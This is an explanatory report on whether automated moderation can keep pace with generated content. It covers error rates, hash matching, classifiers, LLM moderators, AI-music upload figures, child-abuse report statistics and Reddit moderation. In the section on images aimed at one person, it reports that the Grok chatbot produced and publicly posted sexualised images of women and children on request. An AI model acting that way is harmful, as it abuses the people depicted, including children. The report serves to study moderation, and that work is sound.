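# Can automated moderation keep pace when generated content outruns human review?

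## How platforms decide what to remove, and how errors are counted

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks the law or a platform's own rules. Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces all moderate content, mostly under their own rules. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions.

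Platforms have long used software to help decide what to remove. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, traces the practice from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through Facebook's 2017 announcement that it had begun using AI against extremist posts, to the 2020 pandemic, when platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and relied on automation instead, which they continued to use afterward.

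Generative AI strains moderation because one person can now produce abusive, fraudulent or worthless material faster than anyone can read it, while people still handle many hard cases and appeals. Whether automated moderation can keep up depends a good deal on what counts as a mistake. Here, violating content means material that breaks the law or the platform's rules, and a legitimate user is someone whose posts and account break neither.

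### From upload to appeal

Suppose a nurse uploads a short video on how to check for breast lumps to a platform that allows nudity in health education. Software examines the video before anyone watches it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes such a check, which covers keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio.

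Some checks are simple. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, lists rate limits, which cap how fast one account can post, and matching, which catches copies of material the company has already judged violating. In hash matching, software reduces a file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known violating files. For images of child sexual abuse, TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation, which are child-protection organisations. The nurse filmed her video yesterday, so it has no match among known violating files.

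Next, a program called a classifier scores each item on how likely it is to violate the platform's rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses this score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The company sets a threshold score above which software acts without human review. TikTok removes content automatically only when confidence is high, and gives nudity and youth safety as examples of clear-cut areas where it does this.

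A model trained to detect bare breasts may mistakenly remove a nurse's video because it shows them. More than 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. That is the right outcome for abuse, but it also means that only the uploader is likely to notice a mistaken removal.

If the score had fallen in the uncertain middle, the video would have gone to a human reviewer. Reviewers can't take everything in the order it arrives, so platforms use software to rank the queue. Meta ranks posts by severity, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break its rules. Many of the posts that reach reviewers have to be judged in context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the examples of bullying, which often depends on the relationship between two people, and racial slurs that some speakers use as self-empowerment. TikTok may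 also send videos with many views back to its moderators for a second look.

Reports from other users go through the same process, and Meta's software settles them automatically where it can analyse the reported post. Anyone can also file a formal notice of illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Meta says that people review all of these notices except duplicates, which get the same decision as the original notice.

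The nurse receives a notice with the reason for the removal, and perhaps a strike on her account. Under TikTok's rules, enough strikes within one policy or one feature can bring a permanent ban, though each strike expires after 90 days. She can appeal, and at TikTok a moderator decides. If the moderator also gets it wrong, a user in the EU can take the case to a certified dispute body outside the company. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

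Software can screen an uploaded post, remove it and notify the user with no person involved. People review ambiguous posts, legal notices and many appeals, and they label the examples used to train classifiers. Meta (2026) plans to give newer AI systems more of the enforcement work over the next few years and rely less on outside review firms. Under this plan, people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

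It is also hard for outsiders to tell which decisions are automated. The DSA requires platforms to record each restriction in a public database, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025. X had marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram had marked none as fully automated, while describing extensive automation in their own reports.

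### What a platform can do to a post or an account

Besides removing a post, platforms can reduce its visibility, stop it from earning money, or suspend the account. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million unpaid posts and other items from Facebook, 81% of them automatically. It terminated 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically. It cut off advertising or other income for about 894,000 pieces of content and 124,000 publishers and creators, all automatically. It also reduced the visibility of content 9 million times for fact-checked misinformation alone.

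The 81% combines very different rates for different types of violation. Software handled 99% of spam removals, but only 15% of removals for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. At these rates, software would handle most of a surge in generated spam, but people would have to handle most of a surge in generated harassment.

Meta notes that a post can be demoted without breaking any rule, so it is unclear what would count as a wrongful demotion.

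### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Leaving that complication aside, a post is either violating or legitimate, and the platform either acts on it or leaves it up.

| | Platform removes or restricts it | Platform leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | Correct removal | False negative (a miss) |
| Legitimate | False positive (a wrongful removal) | Correctly left up |

The usual rates divide these cells by different totals:

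- False positive rate: wrongful removals divided by all legitimate items.
- Precision: correct removals divided by all removals.
- Recall: correct removals divided by all violating items.
- Prevalence: violating items divided by all items, or views of violating items divided by all views.

It is easy to confuse the share of removals that were wrong with the share of all posts that were wrongly removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook at around 91% in the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one removal in eleven was wrong. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in an earlier quarter. These figures can both be true because the first divides by removals and the second by hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of them harmless.

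Platforms that publish prevalence generally measure it by views. Facebook (2019) compared the measurement to sampling air for pollutants. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, so a thousand violating posts that almost nobody sees barely change the figure. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) likewise defines prevalence as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy.

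Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless for judging moderation. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that platforms reported for their own automated systems. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall (the share of violating content that the system catches) of 0.52. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015. Taken at face value, YouTube's figures mean that its system missed almost all violating content.

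All these rates depend on people's judgement of which posts broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on, sometimes with two labellers per post and a third to break ties. Recall and prevalence take more work to measure because violations are rare, so labellers must review many harmless posts to find a few violating ones. Changes in labelling can also affect the results. Measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

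The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns, doesn't measure how often the platform makes mistakes. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that many wronged users never appeal, and that willingness to appeal varies between groups. Reversals can still help reveal a problem. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests to Davy that at least some of the additional actions were against legitimate posts.

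### One million posts, and then a flood

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 violate its rules and 990,000 are legitimate. Its automated system has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it removes 9,000 of the violating posts, misses 1,000, and wrongly removes 9,900 legitimate ones. Precision is 9,000 divided by the 18,900 total removals, or about 48%. More than half of the removed posts are legitimate, even though the system leaves up 99% of legitimate posts. This happens because legitimate posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so 1% of the legitimate posts is more than 90% of the violating ones.

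Now let somebody with a text generator raise the number of violating posts to 100,000, while legitimate users go on posting exactly as before.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Legitimate posts | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Violating posts removed | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate posts removed | 9,900 | 9,900 |
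| Precision | 48% | 90% |
| Violating share of posts left up | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The software is the same in both columns. In general,

precision = (recall × violating posts) ÷ (recall × violating posts + false positive rate × legitimate posts),

so precision climbs whenever violating posts multiply and everything else stands still. The platform could truthfully announce that its precision had almost doubled. Its legitimate users are no better off: the system still removes 9,900 of their posts, and if abusive posts draw as many views as others do, about ten times as much of what they see is abuse.

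A real flood would probably change both rates. Near-identical copies are easy to match, which would raise recall, but a classifier trained on older examples could miss unfamiliar kinds of abuse, which would lower it. To hold misses at 1,000 in the second column, the platform would need a recall of 99%. Lowering the threshold might achieve that, though it usually causes more wrongful removals.

The flood also changes appeals. Suppose half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do one in ten of those whose posts did violate the rules. Before the flood, that makes 5,850 appeals, and a perfect reviewer would reverse 85% of them. Afterwards, there are 13,950 appeals and the reversal rate drops to 35%, again with no change in the software. The same 4,950 people who deserve their posts back are now waiting in a queue more than twice as long.

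### What keeping pace would mean

If precision can nearly double while users see more abuse and wait longer for redress, "keeping pace" needs a stricter definition. It involves three tests, and a platform can pass one while failing another.

The first test is that exposure to abuse does not rise. The natural measure is prevalence by views, which depends on how quickly the platform acts as well as how much abuse it catches. Two of the four reasons Facebook gave for why people still see harmful content are delays. People saw the post before anyone detected or reported it, or while it waited for review. The platform in the example fails this test.

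The second test is that wrongful removals do not rise, either in number or as a share of legitimate posts. The count should also include lost income and suspended accounts. The platform in the example passes this test, but it still wrongly removes 9,900 posts, the same number as before.

The third is that the platform corrects its mistakes soon enough to matter, which depends heavily on review capacity, the number of items human reviewers can decide in a given period. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours for deciding complaints from people whose posts or accounts it had restricted on Facebook and Instagram. That is fast, but half of the complaints took longer, and the median doesn't show how much longer. How soon is soon enough also depends on what was restricted. The nurse's video will be about as useful next week as it is today, but a post about tomorrow's election won't be, and a shop that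 loses its account in December may have lost most of the year's trade by the time someone restores it.

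## How generated content changes the volume and cost of abuse

In the worked example, only the number of violating posts changed. Text, image and music generators also make each item cheaper to produce, make items less alike, and help them pass for the work of ordinary people. These changes strain different parts of the moderation system. They are also hard to measure, and some of the best-known figures for generated abuse actually measure something else.

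### What gets harder, and for which defence

Removing a post protects the people who would have seen it, and it also wastes the sender's money. Cheap generation weakens the second effect. Suppose a scammer earns an average of 50 cents from each post that stays up. If a post costs 25 cents to produce, the scammer loses money once the platform removes more than half of them. If a generator cuts the cost to half a cent, the platform has to remove more than 99%. In general,

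break-even removal rate = 1 − (cost per item ÷ earnings per item that stays up).

Digital Watch's *AI slop's meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026* applies the same reasoning to low-quality filler, noting that even minimal engagement can pay through advertising or affiliate links when an item costs almost nothing to make. To restore the old deterrent, a platform must either catch nearly everything, which usually means more wrongful removals, or reduce the earnings of the items it misses.

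A larger volume of items mainly strains human reviewers. A platform can run its classifiers on more computers, but its reviewers don't read faster when the queue grows.

Variety is a problem for hash matching, which works because people share the same files repeatedly. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, online companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, 13.9 million of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million of them unique. One child's images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. An analyst labels a file once, software recognises later copies, and staff can concentrate on files they haven't seen.

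Once a person has reviewed an image, hash matching stops later copies of it, so a thousand copies need only one human decision. But hash matching can't catch an image the first time it appears. Because a generator can make a new variation for every upload, a thousand generated variations may each need a separate human decision.

Classifiers, reviewers and the users who report suspicious posts all rely on signs that a post is fake, and better imitation leaves fewer of those signs. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, used to recognise many AI-generated images by their overly polished look. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025, when some of the images became grainy and badly lit like ordinary snapshots. Generators can also help people imitate whole communities.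 Meta describes a Russian network that used AI-generated content to pose as grassroots news in sub-Saharan Africa, and a Pakistani one that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and produce photorealistic video. As fakes come to look more like ordinary posts, a classifier that catches them is also likely to flag more ordinary posts by mistake.

### Half of the uploads, very little of the listening

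A count of generated content can mean items made, items uploaded or items seen. Usually only the AI company knows how many items its users made, and only the platform knows how many people saw them, so most public figures cover uploads or removals. Music is an exception because Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes figures for both uploads and listening.

Since early 2025, Deezer has scanned the tracks it receives for signatures that distinguish the output of song generators such as Suno and Udio from human recordings. In January 2025 it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* and an article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency,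 give later counts. Dividing each count by its share of uploads gives a rough total, and subtracting the count from that total gives a rough figure for all other tracks.

| | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
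| June 2026 | 90,000 | just over 50% | just under 90,000 |

Other uploads barely changed, so the AI-generated tracks added to the supply of ordinary music. This resembles the worked example, where legitimate users kept posting as before. The calculation assumes that the detector is accurate, since any generated track it misses is counted in the right-hand column. Growth may have paused. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, reports nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about the same as in June, with their share of deliveries exceeding half only on peak days.

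Fully AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads, accounting for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody had faked the plays to collect royalties. If 85% is right, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

The contrast is real, but it makes the situation look a little better than it is. Streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous records, and most new songs by unknown humans presumably don't get many plays either. Deezer also removes the tracks it detects as generated from its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the figure is low partly because this defence is working. Deezer's researcher Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company did this to gauge how many people were finding the songs on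 their own.

The audience for AI-generated music also appears to be growing. In November 2025 this music made up only about 0.5% of streams. In October 2026 more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low bar, but it shows that this music has some listeners. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks.

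Evidence about books is much thinner. *AI Has Supercharged Internet Content Across Every Domain, Finds The Economist*, a short summary of the magazine's reporting, puts Amazon's new e-books at roughly 100,000 a month before ChatGPT and about 300,000 by late 2025. It gives no counting method, and a count of new releases doesn't show how many of the books were AI-generated or how many sold. The summary also says that about 75,000 AI-generated songs now appear daily, up from 10,000. Those numbers closely match Deezer's, which Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* puts at more than two million tracks a month in April 2026. The song figure is therefore probably Deezer's count of tracks delivered to its own service, not a total for the whole internet.

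### Fraud doesn't need an audience

A platform may well be able to leave clumsy poems and forgettable songs alone if people rarely see them. But a lack of real listeners is no reason to ignore fraud, because the person who uploads a song can also supply fake ones.

Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue, as WIPO explains, so when fraudsters collect royalties by having bots play their songs, less is left for everyone else, including working musicians. A generator can supply as many songs as the fraudsters want. With thousands of tracks, they can spread the fake plays so thinly that no single song has a suspicious number.

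Most of the streaming fraud on Deezer uses music that isn't AI-generated. Deezer classes 8% of all its streams as fraudulent, according to Music In Africa. Even if 85% of the plays of AI-generated tracks were fake, those fake plays would make up between about a tenth and a third of the fraudulent streams.

Deezer's response mainly lowers the earnings side of the break-even formula. It pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, so a track can stay on the service and earn its uploader nothing. In July 2026 Deezer said it would also delete AI-generated tracks that were directly linked to fraudulent streams or that nobody had played for six months, Paste Magazine reported. Deleting the unplayed tracks is closer to routine cleanup than to a penalty for fraud.

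### The million reports that weren't AI-generated images

Deezer's figures are unusually clear. The most widely repeated figure for AI-generated child abuse imagery was not clear at all.

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but hundreds of thousands of the 2025 reports did not concern AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how a misunderstanding of these figures spread (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that companies had filed 485,000 such reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated material. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that all of Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it used to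 train AI models for matches with known images of real victims.

The confusion came from a checkbox. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the total for 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
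| Other abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users working with or altering an abuse file, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate imagery from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports came from companies checking their own training data. Around 182,000, or 12%, involved people who had, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse imagery, and some of the 133,000 unclear reports may belong in this group. The 182,000 figure counts reports about users, including failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how many images are in circulation.

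For images, the nearest figure is the 158,000 images and videos that NCMEC's staff classified as AI-generated between 2023 and the end of 2025. Companies sent in 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so the known AI-generated share is well under 1%. The true share must be somewhat higher, because people can't label fakes that they mistake for photographs. Over the same three years, companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. NCMEC argues that the label matters because police use it to decide which cases to investigate first, and a picture may show either a real child in danger or a child who doesn't exist.

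Automated detection can also add to the volume of reports when no abuser is involved. Amazon's scans sent more than a million reports to NCMEC, whose staff have to find the urgent ones. NCMEC could do very little with Amazon's reports because they contained neither the file nor its hash. Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon's AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The company told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold for its scans, which produced a high percentage of false positives. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on.

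### What the British hotline finds

The IWF's numbers are smaller but more reliable, because its analysts assess each item against UK law. They identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. That 260-fold rise made headlines, but the total for images and videos rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*. The total rose much less because still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to 4,586. Analysts believe that some offenders switched to video when good open-source video generators became available in 2025.

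The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 of them in that period, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. A fairer comparison is with 2024, when the total was much higher, and the pace has not quite doubled since then. The IWF cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports, and nobody knows how many images its small team didn't find.

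In 2025 AI-generated images made up 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded, so they have not yet overwhelmed its work. The small share is little comfort, though, because offenders often base new images on real victims, some of whose photographs have circulated for years. The IWF also found subscription sites offering models of particular children, which customers could use to generate whatever images they chose. This material harms those children even without a large audience, and measuring its prevalence by views on a big platform would reveal little about that harm because some of it circulates on the dark web.

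### Images aimed at one person

Measuring prevalence by views also gives almost no weight to faked nudes of people the maker knows. If a boy makes such a picture of a classmate and thirty people see it, those thirty views are a negligible share of a platform's billions, but the viewers may include everyone in her class.

"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have made such pictures easy to produce, and the IWF has found that some can now also produce sexual videos. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for these apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 3,700 a day. It also sent legal demands to 46 companies that had advertised them. The 344,000 figure excludes advertisements that Meta missed, and it doesn't measure how many people saw an advertisement before it was removed, how many installed an app or how many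 pictures they made.

Report Remove is a UK service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports about images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than generative AI. The reports probably cover only a small share of victims, because a child has to know that the image exists, know about the service and be willing to use it.

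With most nudify apps, a person makes the picture in one place and shares it in another, which gives the second company a chance to stop it. In January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to produce sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, often directly under the original photograph, so those images were published without passing through a second company, and the subject could hardly avoid seeing them. But because xAI ran both the generator and the platform, it could refuse a request before there was any image to moderate, which a platform can't do when its users upload finished files.

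xAI also appears in NCMEC's list of companies whose reports in 2025 mostly lacked the information needed to work out where an offence had happened. NCMEC says that xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

### Volunteers who read it so that others don't have to

Volunteers moderate each Reddit community, or subreddit, and write many of its rules. They are often the first people to deal with generated material. Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, describes a Cornell study in which researchers interviewed 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits. The moderators worried that AI-generated posts lower the quality of what people read and disrupt relationships between members, and that rules against such posts are very hard to enforce.

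Fifteen interviews with Reddit moderators describe how generated content has changed their work. A moderator used to ask mainly whether a post was abusive or off-topic, and could usually answer by reading it. Now the moderator may also have to decide whether a person wrote it. There is no dependable way to tell, and a wrong guess can mean publicly accusing a legitimate user of being a fraud. The interviews can't establish how much of Reddit is machine-written, and moderators who are fed up with the problem may have been more willing to talk about it.

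Some moderators now ban whole subjects instead of judging each post. In spring 2026 the programming subreddit temporarily banned all content related to large language models because of repetitive posts and worsening discussion. A ban on a subject is much easier to enforce than a ban on generated text, but it also shuts out programmers who want to discuss language models in their own words.

The moderators' experience also shows that uploaded posts can create work even when few members see them. If a moderator deletes a generated post within a minute, hardly any members see it, and moderation has succeeded by the usual measure of exposure. But the moderator still had to read the post, which takes as long as it did before.

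## How automated systems detect abuse

Platforms try to handle most posts automatically to spare human reviewers. The usual methods are hash matching and classifiers, both of which checked the nurse's video. Some platforms now also use an LLM moderator, a large language model that is given the platform's written rules and used to judge whether a post breaks them. All of these methods can work without establishing whether a post is machine-generated.

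### Hash matching recognises copies

Hash matching comes in two versions, which fingerprint files differently. In the exact version, a formula converts the whole file into a short string of characters, and software looks for that string in the list. The same file always produces the same string, and two different files practically never share one, so false matches are extremely rare. But even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different string, so exact matching no longer recognises a photograph after a messaging app compresses it.

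Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes because it describes how a picture looks. A typical method shrinks the picture, drops the colour and records whether each part of the remaining pattern lies above or below the middle value. That gives a row of perhaps 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions where their rows differ. A compressed copy might differ from the original in five positions, while two unrelated photographs would differ in about half of them, or 128. The platform sets a limit on how many differences still count as a match, say 30. A higher limit catches more heavily altered copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike.

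Each check takes very little computation, since the software only calculates a fingerprint and searches a list. Most of the effort goes into having people judge the original files. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Hash matching presumably found a large part of that, because people often share the same files, but the figure doesn't separate it from other methods.

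Hash matching misses newly generated images, and it can't reveal why someone posted a file. A news report that shows part of a terrorist recruitment video may match the original just as well as a supporter's copy. This hardly matters for child abuse imagery, which is unacceptable in any context, but it matters a great deal for propaganda and war footage. If a reviewer adds a legitimate picture to the list by mistake, the software will flag every copy of it.

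### Classifiers learn from labels

A classifier can assess a post that nobody has seen before. To build one, a company collects many posts, pays people to label each as violating or legitimate, and runs a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier gives each new post a score, such as 0.93 for harassment.

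Platforms can run a small classifier on every upload because it uses few resources, but building and updating it takes far more. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that platforms often train a separate model for each rule. New kinds of content require new labels and more training.

Changing a rule is awkward for the same reason. The classifier contains patterns learned from the labels, not the text of the rule. Suppose a platform that used to ban all nudity decides to allow bare breasts in health education. Many of its old labels are now wrong, including those on videos like the nurse's. The platform has to rewrite its guidance, relabel the examples, and retrain and test the model. Until that is done, the classifier keeps applying the old rule.

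Abusers also adapt to filters, so a classifier that did well on last year's abuse may do badly on this year's. Classifiers typically fail by relying on surface resemblance, missing abuse that looks unfamiliar and flagging harmless posts that look like abuse. Some of their decisions are close to arbitrary. Research cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues found that minor choices during development can lead classifiers of similar accuracy to label the same post differently. Those choices may therefore determine whether a borderline post stays up.

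### How a written rule becomes a prompt

Suppose a platform bans threats of violence against a person but allows posts that quote a threat in order to report or condemn it. To have an LLM apply this rule, staff put it into the model's instructions, add definitions and perhaps a few borderline examples, and specify the answer's format. Software then attaches each post, ideally with some of the surrounding conversation, and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The model returns a label, and some models add a confidence score or a written explanation.

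If the platform later decides to allow obvious jokes between friends, staff add a sentence to the instructions, and the change applies from the next post onwards. The model needs no retraining because the instructions are part of its input, along with the post, and its original training taught it to follow written instructions in general.

Some moderation tools built on language models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a policy that the platform has written. Others, such as Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's omni-moderation, have fixed categories of harm, so adding a category requires more training.

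Editing a sentence in a moderation prompt is quick, but checking that the edit works takes longer. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that people still have to draft the new prompt, evaluate it and try it out before they deploy it. This testing is important because small differences in phrasing can change a model's answers. A sentence that allows jokes might also make the model more lenient towards real threats, so staff need to test both. Language models can also be overconfident about posts unlike those in their training data, which is a problem for any platform that uses the model's confidence to decide which posts a person should see.

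### Small models for large volumes

Price and delay are serious obstacles to checking every post with a large model. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a call to a frontier model such as GPT-4o often costs cents, while platforms make billions of moderation decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion decisions would cost $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year. Even a tenth of a cent each would add up to $1 million a day, for posts that each earn the platform very little. If a check is slow, the platform must either keep users waiting or publish the post first and risk people seeing abuse before the check finishes.

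CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a small language model that the company Zentropi built solely to label posts according to a written policy supplied with each post. It has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which its developers estimate is about 1% of the size of frontier models, and it can run on a single consumer graphics card. Across seven areas of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, it was at least as accurate as the frontier models.

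A small moderation model could fail by memorising which posts usually count as bad and ignoring the policy. CoPE's training method, called contradictory example training, counters this by including posts that break one policy but are acceptable under another. Only a model that uses the policy can get both answers right.

CoPE may not be fast enough to filter posts in real time. It answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, but real-time filtering needs an answer within 100 milliseconds, according to the same paper. CoPE may still be quick enough to check posts just after publication.

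A platform can also save money by sending fewer posts to the large model. If cheaper checks settle 99% of a billion daily posts, running the large model on the remaining 1% at one cent per call costs $100,000 a day. However, the large model can't correct a cheaper check's confident mistakes, because those posts never reach it.

### Errors that keep coming back

All of these systems have trouble with some legitimate posts, such as those that are offensive but permitted. Platforms commonly ban attacks on people for their religion or ethnicity while allowing harsh insults against politicians. Both kinds of post contain contempt and swearing, so a classifier that has learned to associate those with violations will remove some of the permitted insults. An LLM moderator can do better if the prompt explains the distinction, but it may still apply a broader idea of offensiveness than the platform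 intended.

Quotation causes a related error. When a woman posts a threat she received, her post contains the same words as the original, so a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two. A language model often can if she writes "look what he sent me" above the quotation. If she wrote that in an earlier post and this one contains only a screenshot, a better model won't help, because the input doesn't include her explanation.

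Automated systems sometimes catch context that human reviewers miss. Meta describes an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. On its own, each action looks harmless to a human reviewer, but an AI system recognised the combination as a threat. However, a system can't tell from account data that two people who insult each other in public are old friends.

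Satirists often write the opposite of what they mean, so a system that takes satire literally will misjudge it. Older classifiers struggle with satire and with changes in everyday language, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Newer language models are supposed to handle both better. Their performance tends to fall in languages other than English, as Neumann and colleagues note, and words can also change meaning between communities that share a language. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. That is a large increase in coverage, but the figures don't measure how often the systems make mistakes in a particular language, such as Swahili.

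Reddit's moderation records show how often simple automation goes wrong on ambiguous posts. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions taken over five years in 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. About 13.5% of the actions were in disputed cases, in which at least two moderators made conflicting decisions. Nearly half of those actions were in cases involving a bot. Usually the bot removed a comment and a person then restored it. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only about 5% of undisputed ones, probably because whether a comment is trolling depends on what its writer intended.

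The bots included AutoModerator, which can remove a comment because it contains a listed word. The records end in November 2022, and none of the bots were LLM moderators. People overturned only a minority of the bots' actions. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, and disputes involving a bot covered only 267,000 actions, including those taken by people, so at least 85% of bot actions led to no dispute. That may partly be because nobody looked at them.

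Alipour and colleagues then tested current language models on 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed. The models agreed with the final human decision less often on the disputed cases. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the researchers treated the last moderator's decision as correct, and in the disputed cases another moderator had disagreed with it. Even so, a model's average accuracy can look good while it performs worst on the cases that people would most want to discuss.

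### The same mistake ten thousand times

Human reviewers make many mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose 10,000 people share a legitimate joke, and a platform divides their posts among ten reviewers, three of whom take it literally. The reviewers remove about 3,000 posts, and someone who appeals to a randomly chosen reviewer has a 70% chance of getting the post back. A single model handling all the posts would remove all 10,000 if it misclassified the joke and none if it classified it correctly. Over many jokes, the model and the reviewers could have the same average error rate, but the model's errors would be concentrated among people who share the jokes it misclassifies.

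A second check is less useful when it repeats the first one's mistakes. If two reviewers each err on 10% of posts, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. Running one model twice with the same prompt mostly produces the same answer, so if it errs on 10% of posts, it will be wrong both times on close to 10%. A second company's model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

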